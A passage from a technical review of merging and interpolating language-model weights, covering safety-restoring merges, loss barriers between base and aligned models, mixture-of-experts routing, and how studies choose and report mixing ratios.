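| RESTA | 57.1 / 5.8 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 56.3 / 18.3 |
| Whole-model average | 64.5 / 8.1 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 65.7 / 17.7 |
| SafeInstruct | 71.2 / 12.2 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 |
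| SafeMERGE | 72.2 / 8.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

RESTA removed most of the new skill in every case. The whole-model average removed about half of Qwen2.5's gain in mathematics but only a quarter of Llama 3.1's. The curves in Farn and colleagues suggest that a different ratio might have given a better balance.

SafeMERGE changes only the layers whose fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. For each layer, it takes the difference V between the aligned and base weights as the safety direction. It then computes

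ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ΔW is the layer's fine-tuning update and CΔW is its projection onto the safety direction. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method averages that layer's update with the update from a separate model trained on safe answers.

The direction of the change matters more than its size. When the threshold used the distance between the updates instead of their angle, Llama 3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1 percent and its rate of harmful answers was 17.4 percent, almost twice the rate with the angle.

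SafeMERGE made three of the four models in the table safer than the original assistant. Simple averaging with the assistant is unlikely to do that, but SafeMERGE also uses new safety training, so it adds safety as well as restoring it. SafeInstruct, which also uses safety data, matched SafeMERGE's task scores to within about a point but produced more harmful answers. The main comparison doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing too much.

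### Translating unsafe updates into safe ones

Many people download LoRA modules that others have trained, and may have neither the domain data nor suitable safety data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with NeWTral, a network that takes a module's weights as input and outputs a safer version of them.

NeWTral learned from pairs of modules, one trained on domain data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Its task was to predict the second module's weights from the first's. Turning every module into roughly the same safe one would destroy its expertise, so NeWTral blends a gentle correction with a more aggressive one, in proportions that it predicts separately for each weight matrix.

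NeWTral reduced the success rate of harmful requests from about 70 percent to 13 percent and kept about 88 percent of the domain knowledge, in tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters and in eight professional domains. It also reduced harmful answers for 12 of 14 modules from a public repository. The repair is incomplete, since harmful requests succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time with modules trained on safety data from the start. Each base model also needs its own NeWTral network, trained on a new set of paired modules.

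Arazzi and colleagues found that the corrections for different domains were almost at right angles, so they argue that no single safety direction can repair every module. This is compatible with SafeMERGE's good results with one direction per layer, because SafeMERGE started from aligned assistants and used the direction only to choose which layers to change, while Arazzi and colleagues started from base models that had no refusals to restore. The angles alone are weak evidence, though, since Hidekel and Raviv found that the similarity of two updates does little to predict how well they combine.

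## When interpolation between base and aligned weights breaks down

Averaging can remove a model's refusals but leave its text fluent, or it can fail more completely and leave a network that barely predicts text. Researchers detect the complete failure as a loss barrier, a rise in loss along the line between the two models. The disappearance of a single behaviour is harder to detect, because it can happen within a narrow range of α where the loss on text may hardly change.

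### Text loss between base and aligned models

The most direct measurements come from *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (September 2026), which interpolated between released models and their base models and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The loss, in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 1 nat divides the typical probability (the geometric mean) by e, or about 2.7.

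| Later model | Largest rise above its own loss (nats) | Typical probability divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 2.68 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.73 | 840 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.75 | 2,300 |

For the four models in the first row, loss fell steadily as the base model's share grew, ending 0.04 to 0.09 nats below the aligned model's. The interpolated models therefore predict text well at every ratio tested.

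Text loss is a poor measure of alignment, because base models learn to predict text. Replacing all of Mistral-7B's aligned blocks with the base model's slightly lowered text loss, but the network then tended to continue prompts instead of following them.

Text loss can also fail to reflect lost knowledge. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing any one of the 14 blocks between the first and the last hardly raised the loss, but replacing six blocks together lowered MMLU accuracy from 48.3 to 39.9 percent.

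### What the large rises measure

The 2.68-nat rise for Llama-3.2-1B runs from a loss of 3.22 nats at the aligned end to 5.91 at the base end. Loss therefore peaks at the base model itself, not between two good models. At that loss, the base model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.3 percent, which is implausibly low for a released model.

The likely reason is that the experiment interpolated only the transformer blocks. Its base end would then combine the base model's blocks with the aligned model's embeddings and output layer. Replacing only the last block, which is next to the output layer, raised the loss by 2.76 nats.

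The Qwen2.5-1.5B results support this reading, since all three of its lines should end at the same base model. On the line from the instruct version, the base end has a slightly lower loss than the instruct model. On the lines from Coder and Math, the base end's loss is 6.7 to 7.8 nats higher than the loss of Coder or Math. Loss cannot be negative, so it must be at least 6.7 nats at those two base ends. A working instruct model would have a much lower loss, and the base end of its line is slightly lower still, so the three base ends can't all be the same network.

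The large rises therefore show that the base blocks do not fit the specialised models' embeddings and output layers, but not what would happen if one averaged every weight. There may still be a real barrier, at least for Coder, where replacing a single block raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks, compared with 10 of 28 for Math.

The size of the barrier also depends on the baseline. Llama-3.2-1B has a barrier of about 1.3 nats under the usual definition, which subtracts the average of the two endpoint losses, but zero if the higher loss is subtracted instead, as Song and Zheng do. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss barrier only for models with roughly equal losses, which this pair does not have.

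### Continued pretraining and distance

Coder and Math are versions of the Qwen2.5 base model with extensive further training on code and mathematics, respectively. The average cosine similarity between their blocks and the base model's is about 0.70 for Coder and 0.53 for Math, compared with more than 0.99 for the instruct models. The study concludes that continued pretraining can move a model out of the region where averaging works, while ordinary post-training does not.

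The study's measurements suggest that the type of training does not reliably predict how much the weights change. Instruction tuning changed the weights by 61 percent of their size in the first Gemma 2B model, 36 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The study did not measure loss between the base and instruction-tuned weights of the first Gemma, so it does not show whether such a large alignment update creates a loss barrier.

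### Longer training and different training methods

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, varied the length of training directly. They used LoRA to train Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters in each of five areas, including code, mathematics and safety. They continued training to five times the length that gave the lowest validation loss.

Loss barriers between pairs of these specialists grew with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA's restricted updates keep the models in the same low-loss region, but they did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

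Despite the low barriers, an equal average of the specialists lost 14 to 23 points of mean accuracy with the longest training. At 4 billion parameters, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 25.5 percent at the best training length to 6.0 percent at the longest. For TIES merges of the same specialists, the rate rose from 53.5 to 64.0 percent, so the safety update was still usable, and the plain average had diluted it or let other updates interfere. Interpolating a model with its own earlier version avoids interference from other specialists' updates but still dilutes the safety update.

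Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different methods on a shared set of mathematics solutions and interpolated between the resulting models. They found no loss barrier between SFT and several related methods, but report a sharp one between DPO and RIFT, which is supervised training that weights solutions by reward. Along the path between those two models, the loss went from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64.

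The last figure is the DPO model's own loss, which means that much of this "barrier" is the loss rising towards that endpoint's value. Yet the DPO model was the best at the task, solving 93.5 percent of grade-school problems, compared with 87 to 88 percent for the other methods. Its loss is high because the test measures the probability of the final answer immediately after the question, whereas the model normally writes a long solution first. On competition problems it solved, its answers had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the shorter solutions.

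The starting figure is also uncertain. On a different line, Nikolich and colleagues give the RIFT model's own loss as 2.25, so 3.82 is probably the loss at a point partway along its line. If that point is the midpoint, its loss is well below 5.4, the average of the two endpoints. They conclude that interpolation destroys the solution, but they would need the accuracy of the averaged models to show that.

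The direction of the updates doesn't explain a barrier either. The DPO update was almost at right angles to the SFT update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.06. But two SFT runs with different random seeds had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, and Nikolich and colleagues found no barrier between those runs.

A loss barrier can separate models that perform similarly on a standard test, as with the text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Averaging two aligned models with equal scores may therefore produce a poor model, especially if the two handle unfamiliar inputs differently.

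### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. In the sparse version, only the k experts with the highest scores run. A small change in the router's weights can therefore change which experts run.

Suppose k = 1, and alignment lowers one expert's score for some token from 2.0 to 1.0 and raises another's from 1.0 to 1.8. If the token's internal representation stays the same, the averaged scores are 2 − α and 1 + 0.8α. They are equal at α ≈ 0.56, where the layer switches from the first expert to the second.

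Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, identify this discontinuity as the main mathematical difficulty with sparse routing. They also show that reordering the experts along with their router weights doesn't change the layer's output. After matching the experts of independently trained models, they find straight low-loss paths between the models in both dense and sparse versions.

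An aligned model usually inherits its order of experts from the base model, so interpolating between the two probably doesn't require matching their experts first. Tokens can still switch experts as the weights move from one model to the other. The damage would depend on how many tokens switch and how different the experts they switch between are, which the tests on independently trained models do not measure.

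### Why a behaviour can switch suddenly

An ordinary network can also change its behaviour abruptly without a barrier. Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether a model reasons at length. Before training, the model scores the short style 1 point higher, and after training it scores the long style 3 points higher. If the scores change linearly with the interpolation weight α, the long style's lead is −1 + 4α.

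A model that always picks the highest-scoring token switches styles at α = 0.25, while one that samples changes more gradually, using the long style 27 percent of the time at α = 0, 50 percent at 0.25 and 95 percent at 1. The switching point also varies by prompt, which makes the change smoother when results are averaged across prompts. Text loss may barely change because it covers thousands of other tokens.

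In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested such a case by interpolating between two released versions of Qwen3-4B, an instruct model that answers fairly directly and a thinking model that reasons at length first. The table gives average scores over five mathematics tests, in percent, where α is the thinking model's share.

| α | Accuracy | Answer length relative to the thinking model | Answers in thinking mode |
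|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 53 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 73 | 100 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |

(The printed average length at α = 0 is 37.5, but the five individual tests give 32.)

Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but thinking mode went from never appearing at α = 0.3 to always appearing at 0.7. The model at 0.7 was more accurate than both endpoints and wrote about a quarter less than the thinking model. At 0.5, the model used thinking mode for 83 percent of grade-school problems but only 50 to 54 percent of the hardest competition problems, the opposite of what a user would want.

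Results were worse for a second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On one set of competition problems, the averaged model at α = 0.5 wrote 15,330 tokens per answer, close to the reasoning model's 17,887. But it solved only 20 percent of the problems, the same share as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which used 1,470 tokens per answer.

Yang and colleagues infer linear mode connectivity for the Qwen3 pair from a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, but similarity alone cannot establish this. Llama-3.2-1B's blocks are also at least 0.99 similar to their base versions, yet replacing the last block raised the loss sharply. The accuracy of the averaged models is better evidence that interpolating between the Qwen3 models works.

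### The uneven IFEval scores

Linear averages of Qwen2.5-7B's base and instruct weights show a stranger pattern. The table gives the accuracy percentages that Hu and colleagues report.

| α | IFEval, linear | IFEval, SLERP | MMLU-Pro, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 23.1 | 35.5 | 44.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| 0.4 | 27.0 | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
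| 0.6 | 32.7 | 53.4 | 45.6 |
| 0.7 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 45.8 |
| 0.8 | 36.4 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| 0.9 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 45.2 |

The IFEval scores for linear interpolation appear to fall on two smooth curves. At α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they are within 3 points of SLERP. At the other five ratios, they are 12 to 22 points below SLERP but still rise steadily from 23.1 to 36.4.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since IFEval has 541 prompts and a standard error of about 2 points. A loss barrier should have lowered scores on the other tests as well, but scores on MMLU-Pro and hard mathematics changed smoothly. A behavioural threshold would normally move the score once, not back and forth.

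A difference in the test set-up would explain the results better. A released model consists of weights plus files that define its tokenizer, chat template and end-of-answer token. Someone who merges two models has to choose which model's files to keep. If some averaged models had the wrong end-of-answer token, for example, they might have kept writing after a good answer and broken an instruction about its length or ending. MMLU-Pro would not reveal this, because it only compares the probabilities of the answer options. Hu and colleagues do not report which files the merges used, so the exact cause is a guess.

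At α = 0.5, SLERP gives the linear average multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2), which is almost 1 when the angle Ω between the base and aligned weights is small. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two averages had identical accuracy and calibration error on all three multiple-choice tests. But on IFEval, the linear average scored 20.0 percent and the SLERP average 24.8 percent, a difference of 26 prompts between nearly identical sets of weights. For Qwen2.5-3B at the same ratio, the two methods matched on IFEval as well as on the multiple-choice tests.

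The released models may also have been tested under different conditions from the averaged ones. For Gemma-3-12B, each step of 0.1 in α up to 0.9 raised the calibration error on MMLU-Pro by 0.035 to 0.055. The step from 0.9 to the released instruct model (α = 1.0) raised it by 0.103, and the next step, to α = 1.1, raised it by 0.015. Using the chat template for the released model but not for the averaged ones could cause this jump, since Huang and colleagues found that templates increase confident errors. If so, part of the apparent calibration gain from averaging came from the test set-up.

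Special-token weights could also cause a genuine failure. Chat markers are rare in ordinary text, so a base model may have learned little about them, and averaging would weaken what the aligned model learned. But scores should then decline gradually or drop at a single threshold, not alternate.

### Checks before trusting an average

Several inexpensive checks can separate a bad average from a bad test:

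1. Build the models at α = 0 and α = 1 with the same merging software, and confirm that they match the released models. This would expose a hybrid endpoint like the one in the Llama-3.2-1B test.
2. Use the same tokenizer, chat template and end marker for every aligned and averaged model. Read some complete answers and count how many fail to stop.
3. Compare linear averaging with SLERP at α = 0.5. If the weights barely differ but the scores differ a lot, look for the cause in the set-up first.
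4. Plot text loss against a straight line between the two endpoint losses, so that a climb towards a worse endpoint does not look like a hump.
5. Test each behaviour that alignment added separately, and try extra ratios wherever it changes quickly.

For a mixture-of-experts model, one can also count how many tokens change experts between neighbouring ratios.

### Realigning neurons and other repairs

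If a barrier remains after these checks, one option is to leave the most sensitive blocks at their aligned values. In Llama-3.2-1B, that would mean averaging everything except the first and last blocks. The fall in MMLU after replacing six blocks suggests that low text loss would not be enough to validate the result.

Li and Shen used a more elaborate repair, realigning the models' hidden units before averaging. This reduced the barrier between two separately trained versions of Pythia-6.9B from 3.74 to 0.18 nats, and between two versions of OLMo-7B from 8.10 to 1.53 nats. Realigning the larger models took about a day on four GPUs.

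The repaired averages were still much worse than the original models at answering questions. Scores are in percent, and random guessing would get about 25 on both tests.

| Pythia-1B | SciQ (science questions) | ARC Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9 | 56.7 |
| Plain average | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| Average after realignment | 64.4 | 37.2 |

This may be partly because Li and Shen optimised the realignment on Wikipedia text and then measured loss on similar text. One tenth of the way along the repaired Pythia-6.9B line, perplexity was 9.7, against about 13 at both ends. The averaged models had apparently adapted to that kind of text, which would make the barrier look smaller than it is for other uses.

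Realignment did help slightly in a different setting. Kiss and colleagues realigned pairs of wide image classifiers and moved each model's weights a tenth of the way towards its partner's. This raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average, while the same move without realignment lowered it by 0.07.

A base model and its aligned version probably need little reordering of hidden units before interpolation. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports a test in which shuffling the hidden units in one block of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model left the block's outputs unchanged but reduced the similarity of its feed-forward weights to the instruct version's from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high similarity before the shuffle means that post-training had left the units in their original order.

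Coder's similarity of 0.70 to the general base model also suggests that most of its units kept their positions while further training changed their weights. Averaging with a closer ancestor is therefore more promising than rearranging neurons. To recover skills that an instruction-tuned Coder model lost in alignment, one would average it with the Coder base model instead of the general Qwen2.5 base model.

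## Choosing the mixing ratio and reading the trade-off curves

Two models that average well still need a mixing ratio. Most studies try several ratios and report the best one, often on the same tests used to choose it. This makes averaging look better than it is, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Many studies also omit the easy comparison with keeping both models and switching between them.

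### Sweeps, defaults and searches

Making the averaged models for a sweep of mixing ratios is quick, but testing them takes longer. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made nine averages of two 8-billion-parameter models in 40 minutes, not counting the tests. Instruction-tuning one of the two models took more than 18 hours on the same kind of GPU.

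A careful sweep chooses α on held-out validation questions and reports scores on different ones. A fixed default needs no questions at all. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* recommends 0.5 when nothing is known about the application, and Hu and colleagues also suggest 0.5. (The 0.2 that Lin and colleagues recommend probably refers to the SFT model's share.)

When several models each have their own mixing weight, a full grid becomes too large to test, so researchers use search algorithms or gradients instead. *SLIM* (2026) tests a small planned set of mixtures. For three models, the smallest design has six points, with each model alone and each pair in equal shares. For two models, the same design would have three points, at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, which is enough to fit a parabola.

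A parabola fitted to scores at three mixing ratios can closely estimate the best ratio. Gemma-3-12B scores 42.35, 44.07 and 39.82 percent on MMLU-Pro at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. The parabola through these points peaks at α = 0.39 with a score of 44.2, and the full SLERP sweep found its best score, 44.25, at α = 0.4. But the same method fails for Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval, where it predicts 60.5 percent at α = 0.9 and the actual score was 39.2.

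Some behaviours change too abruptly with the mixing ratio to fit a smooth curve. *M2A* (2026) merged an agent model with a reasoning model and measured the length of the merged model's reasoning. The length often stayed close to the agent model's at low ratios, then jumped almost to the response limit as the ratio increased.

### Why the best of nine looks too good

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on N questions has a standard error of

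√(p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose nine averaged models all have a true accuracy of 50 percent. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high if the errors are independent. The errors of neighbouring averages are correlated, which reduces the excess to about 0.66 standard errors if the correlation is 0.8. The table gives the results in percentage points.

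| Questions | Standard error | Excess of best of nine, independent errors | Excess, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 12,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The best averages of Gemma-3-12B and 27B beat both endpoints on MMLU-Pro, by 1.9 and 2.5 points respectively. Choosing the highest-scoring average cannot explain these gains, because the benchmark has about 12,000 questions. On GPQA, Hu and colleagues highlight a Llama-3.1-8B average that scored 33.0 percent, compared with 31.5 for the base model and 29.1 for the instruction-tuned one. But GPQA has only about 1,200 test items, so choosing the best of nine averages could add 0.9 to 2.0 points by itself, and the 1.5-point gain over the base model may not be real.

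Choosing α on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half removes this bias, but it makes the score noisier and requires labelled examples. Hu and colleagues call their method zero-shot and criticise temperature scaling for needing a labelled validation set. This is fair only if they use a fixed default ratio, because finding the best ratio for each model also took labelled test questions.

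### Tossing a coin between the two models

The simplest alternative to averaging is to store both models and send each query to the later one with probability α, so each query still runs only one model. The expected score then lies on the straight line between the two models' scores. Averaged CLIP models never scored below this line on ImageNet or the five shifted test sets.

An average can be on the Pareto front and still fall below this line. If one endpoint is better at knowledge questions and the other at following instructions, neither dominates an average that scores between them on both tests. That average could still score worse on both tests than choosing an endpoint by coin flip.

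The next table compares the coin with the midpoint SLERP averages that Hu and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the averaged model's score, then the coin's, in percent. Fixing α at 0.5 also avoids picking the best of nine values.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 / 28.9 | 35.5 / 45.7 | 21.9 / 22.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1 / 41.1 | 47.5 / 48.2 | 43.0 / 36.1 |
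| Gemma-3-27B | 51.9 / 48.6 | 51.9 / 50.5 | 52.6 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.0 / 28.4 | 24.8 / 32.0 | 10.6 / 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.4 / 32.4 | 39.4 / 39.5 | 20.5 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 / 43.3 | 51.4 / 50.4 | 28.7 / 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 / 35.2 | 23.7 / 40.4 | 11.5 / 12.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, averaging beats the coin for all seven models and beats both endpoints for six of them. The gain there seems solid. On hard mathematics, averaging clearly beats the coin for the two larger Gemma models but loses for the other five, by up to 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On IFEval, it roughly ties the coin for four models and loses by 7 to 17 points for the other three.

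Hu and colleagues say that merging consistently reveals models more accurate than both parents. This fairly describes their MMLU-Pro results, but no SLERP average of these seven models, at any ratio, scored above the instruction-tuned model on IFEval or hard mathematics. They plot the straight line for comparison and say the averaged models dominate it, but those charts show accuracy against calibration within a single test.

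Randomly choosing which of the two models answers also provides a baseline for calibration. Mixing their answers partly cancels any opposite errors in confidence, so the baseline's ECE can be no higher than the weighted average of the two models' ECEs. For Gemma-3-12B, that limit is 0.279 at the midpoint and the weight-averaged model's ECE is 0.265, at most slightly better than random switching. Averaging worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B, with an ECE of 0.148 against a limit of 0.257.

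### Sending each query to the better model

Unlike a coin flip, a router that recognises the kind of task can send knowledge questions to one parent model and instructions to the other. If it always chooses correctly, it gets the better parent's score on every test, so an average has to beat both parents on a test to beat the router there. For Gemma-3-27B, such a router would score 49.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, 80.6 on IFEval and 63.1 on hard mathematics. The midpoint average scores 2.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but 28.7 points lower on IFEval and 10.5 points lower on hard mathematics.

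Real routers make mistakes, and these can greatly reduce performance when the models are narrow specialists. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) fine-tuned models for separate customer-support tasks. Their Qwen3-8B specialist in chatbot responses scored 42.3 on its own task but only 18.1 on question answering, where the original model scored 49.0. A released base model and its instruction-tuned version differ less on many tasks, so some routing mistakes would matter less.

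A router can also switch between models in the middle of an answer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) always takes the first token from the aligned model. After that, one of its rules uses the base model whenever the probability of that model's top token falls below a threshold, which is when many continuations are plausible. Another rule takes content words from the base model and the rest from the aligned one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the same method and the hypothesis behind it, that two models together can balance diversity and quality better than either alone. The method competes with weight averaging as a way to make answers more varied, though it may have to run both models for each token.

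### The Wolof models

Lecorvé and colleagues tuned their mixing ratios (0.6 after SFT, equal thirds after DPO) on validation data using only the 8-billion-parameter model, then used the same ratios for every size. The table gives an overall score, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and the maximum is 1.

| Model size | After SFT | After SFT and averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
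| 4B | 0.35 | −1.53 |
| 1.7B | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 4B model collapsed at a ratio that helped the two larger ones. Lecorvé and colleagues suggest that each size may need its own settings, and they released the three smaller models without averaging.

Something other than a bad ratio may have contributed to the collapse. The collapsed model still scored 0.26 on knowledge, compared with 0.32 before averaging, while its score for generating Wolof fell from 0.25 to −7.74. An earlier Qwen2.5-7B model from the same project failed in much the same way, scoring −10.56 after SFT on one particular data mix, without any averaging. A model that doesn't stop writing could get such scores on measures that count errors. If that happened here, the fix may be an end-of-answer setting rather than a different α.

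The equal-thirds recipe has weaker support. At 14B, adding DPO before averaging left the overall score at 0.47, and at 8B it raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.44. The results table's caption also describes every average as 40/60, so it is unclear which recipe produced the later scores.

### The clinical merge

Lyu and colleagues averaged two models derived from Llama-3.1-8B. One was further pretrained on clinical notes and medical literature, and the other was Meta's instruction-tuned release. The instruction-tuned model's weight in the average is α. Scores are percentages, and the coin's scores are in brackets.

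| Model | Medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | 69.0 | 22.4 |
| SLERP, α = 0.4 | 70.4 (68.8) | not given |
| SLERP, α = 0.7 | 69.7 (68.6) | 51.7 (43.5) |
| Instruction-tuned model | 68.5 | 52.5 |

At α = 0.7, the average beats the coin on both measures and closes 97 percent of the gap in instruction following, a better result than most of the midpoint averages above. But Lyu and colleagues chose their ratios on the same tests they report, so the small medical gains are less certain than the 8-point advantage on IFEval.

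The endpoint score of 52.5 percent is also odd, because Hu and colleagues report 73.0 percent on IFEval for the same instruction-tuned model. The two groups summarise IFEval slightly differently, but a gap of 20 points suggests a difference in set-up, such as the chat template. The gap affects how to interpret both studies. If 52.5 were the right endpoint for the Llama averages in the coin comparison, the coin would score about 30 instead of 40.4, and the midpoint average's loss would shrink from 17 points to 6 or 7.

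Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the merged models on five clinical writing tasks. The SLERP average at 0.4 beat an instruction-tuned clinical model on all five, while the linear average at 0.5 lost to it on all five. SLERP and linear averaging usually give very similar weights, so the difference may come from variation between training runs, unless the clinical pretraining had moved the weights unusually far.

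### Do defaults carry over?

A ratio that suits a group of models on average can be wrong for one of them. Laskar and colleagues used α = 0.5 to average each customer-support specialist with the instruction-tuned model it came from, and this improved performance on other tasks for all five models they tested. They also ran a full sweep for one Qwen3.5-9B specialist, which labels the outcome of a call. Accuracy on that task rose from 49.8 percent in the original model to 82.2 at α = 0.3, close to the full specialist's 84.4. This was 22 points above the accuracy expected from sending a random 30 percent of calls to the specialist and the rest to the original model. But the averaged model's ability to identify a call's purpose was near zero beyond α = 0.3, so 0.2 to 0.3 was a better range for this specialist than the default of 0.5.

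The best setting also depends on the task. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) merges eight specialist image models by adding their task vectors at a common scale. Raising that scale from 0.2, the best value on average, to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 40.0 points on scene recognition but raised it by 6.4 points on house-number recognition.

Attempts to predict the mixing ratio have partly succeeded. *αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) searched for shares on a small model and applied them to a larger one from the same family. When four Qwen3 specialists were merged with plain task arithmetic, shares found at 0.6 billion parameters matched a direct search at 4 billion but scored 1.8 points below one at 1.7 billion. Across many sets of shares, the rank correlations between the small and large models' scores were 0.90 and 0.94.

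A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. Two CLIP models had a correlation of 0.84, yet the transferred setting did no better than an equal average and scored 3.1 points below a direct search. For another pair, the correlation was only 0.58 but the gap was 0.4 points. Huang, Tam and colleagues also tried refining the transferred shares on the large model, which closed most or all of the gap. Given the Wolof results, this refinement would be a sensible precaution.

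*CORAM* (2026) proposes a formula for the merging scale, with a constant that depends on how dispersed a measured statistic is. It checks the constant by predicting the best scale for each base model from the others. Only one base model had high dispersion (about 16, compared with 1.3 to 3.5 for the rest), and it needed a different constant. One example is not enough to show whether that constant would work for other high-dispersion models.

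None of these tests covers a change in the two models being mixed. A share of 0.6 between an assistant and its Wolof version is little help in choosing the share between a base model and its instruction-tuned release, because the training and the lost skills are both different.

### What a convincing curve should report

The table compares how four of these studies chose and tested their averages.

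| Study | How it chose α | Safety tests | Trained alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Best on the reported tests, or 0.5 | Two, on two models | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | Best on the reported tests | None | One instruction-tuned clinical model |
| Lecorvé and colleagues | Validation data, at 8B only | Four | DPO |
| Laskar and colleagues | 0.5, with other ratios tried on the reported tests | None | Multi-task, LoRA and sequential training |

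A reader needs every measure at every mixing ratio, including both endpoints, with all models tested using the same software and settings. Otherwise a study can show accuracy at one ratio next to instruction following at another, although no single model has both scores. The measures should include whatever the alignment training was meant to improve. Readers can then draw a straight line between the endpoint scores, which shows the average scores expected from picking one of the two endpoint models at random for each prompt.

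Error bars based on the number of questions are a minimum, and *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* shows 95 percent confidence intervals for selected models. Such error bars don't capture variation between training runs, which can be measured by training the later endpoint several times, choosing α separately for each run on validation data, and reporting the spread. Lecorvé and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted how many runs they could repeat.

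Baselines also need tuning for a comparison to be fair. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* sweeps the scale for every competing training-free method and reports each one at its best. Task arithmetic scores far lower at a scale of 1, which a user might naively choose, than at its best scale. Alternatives that change the training are seldom tuned this way, because testing nine ratios takes much less compute than nine training runs. A study could give each method the same number of settings or the same total computing time, and report which it did.

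Whether weight averaging looks worthwhile can depend on what it is compared with. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B specialists for four tasks from their own company. The specialists' mean score on the tasks they were trained for was 67.6, and averaging each one's weights with the original model's at α = 0.5 raised it to 69.3. A single model trained on all four tasks together scored 69.6. Someone with all the training data would probably prefer that single model to four averaged specialists, but it can't be trained from the finished weights alone.
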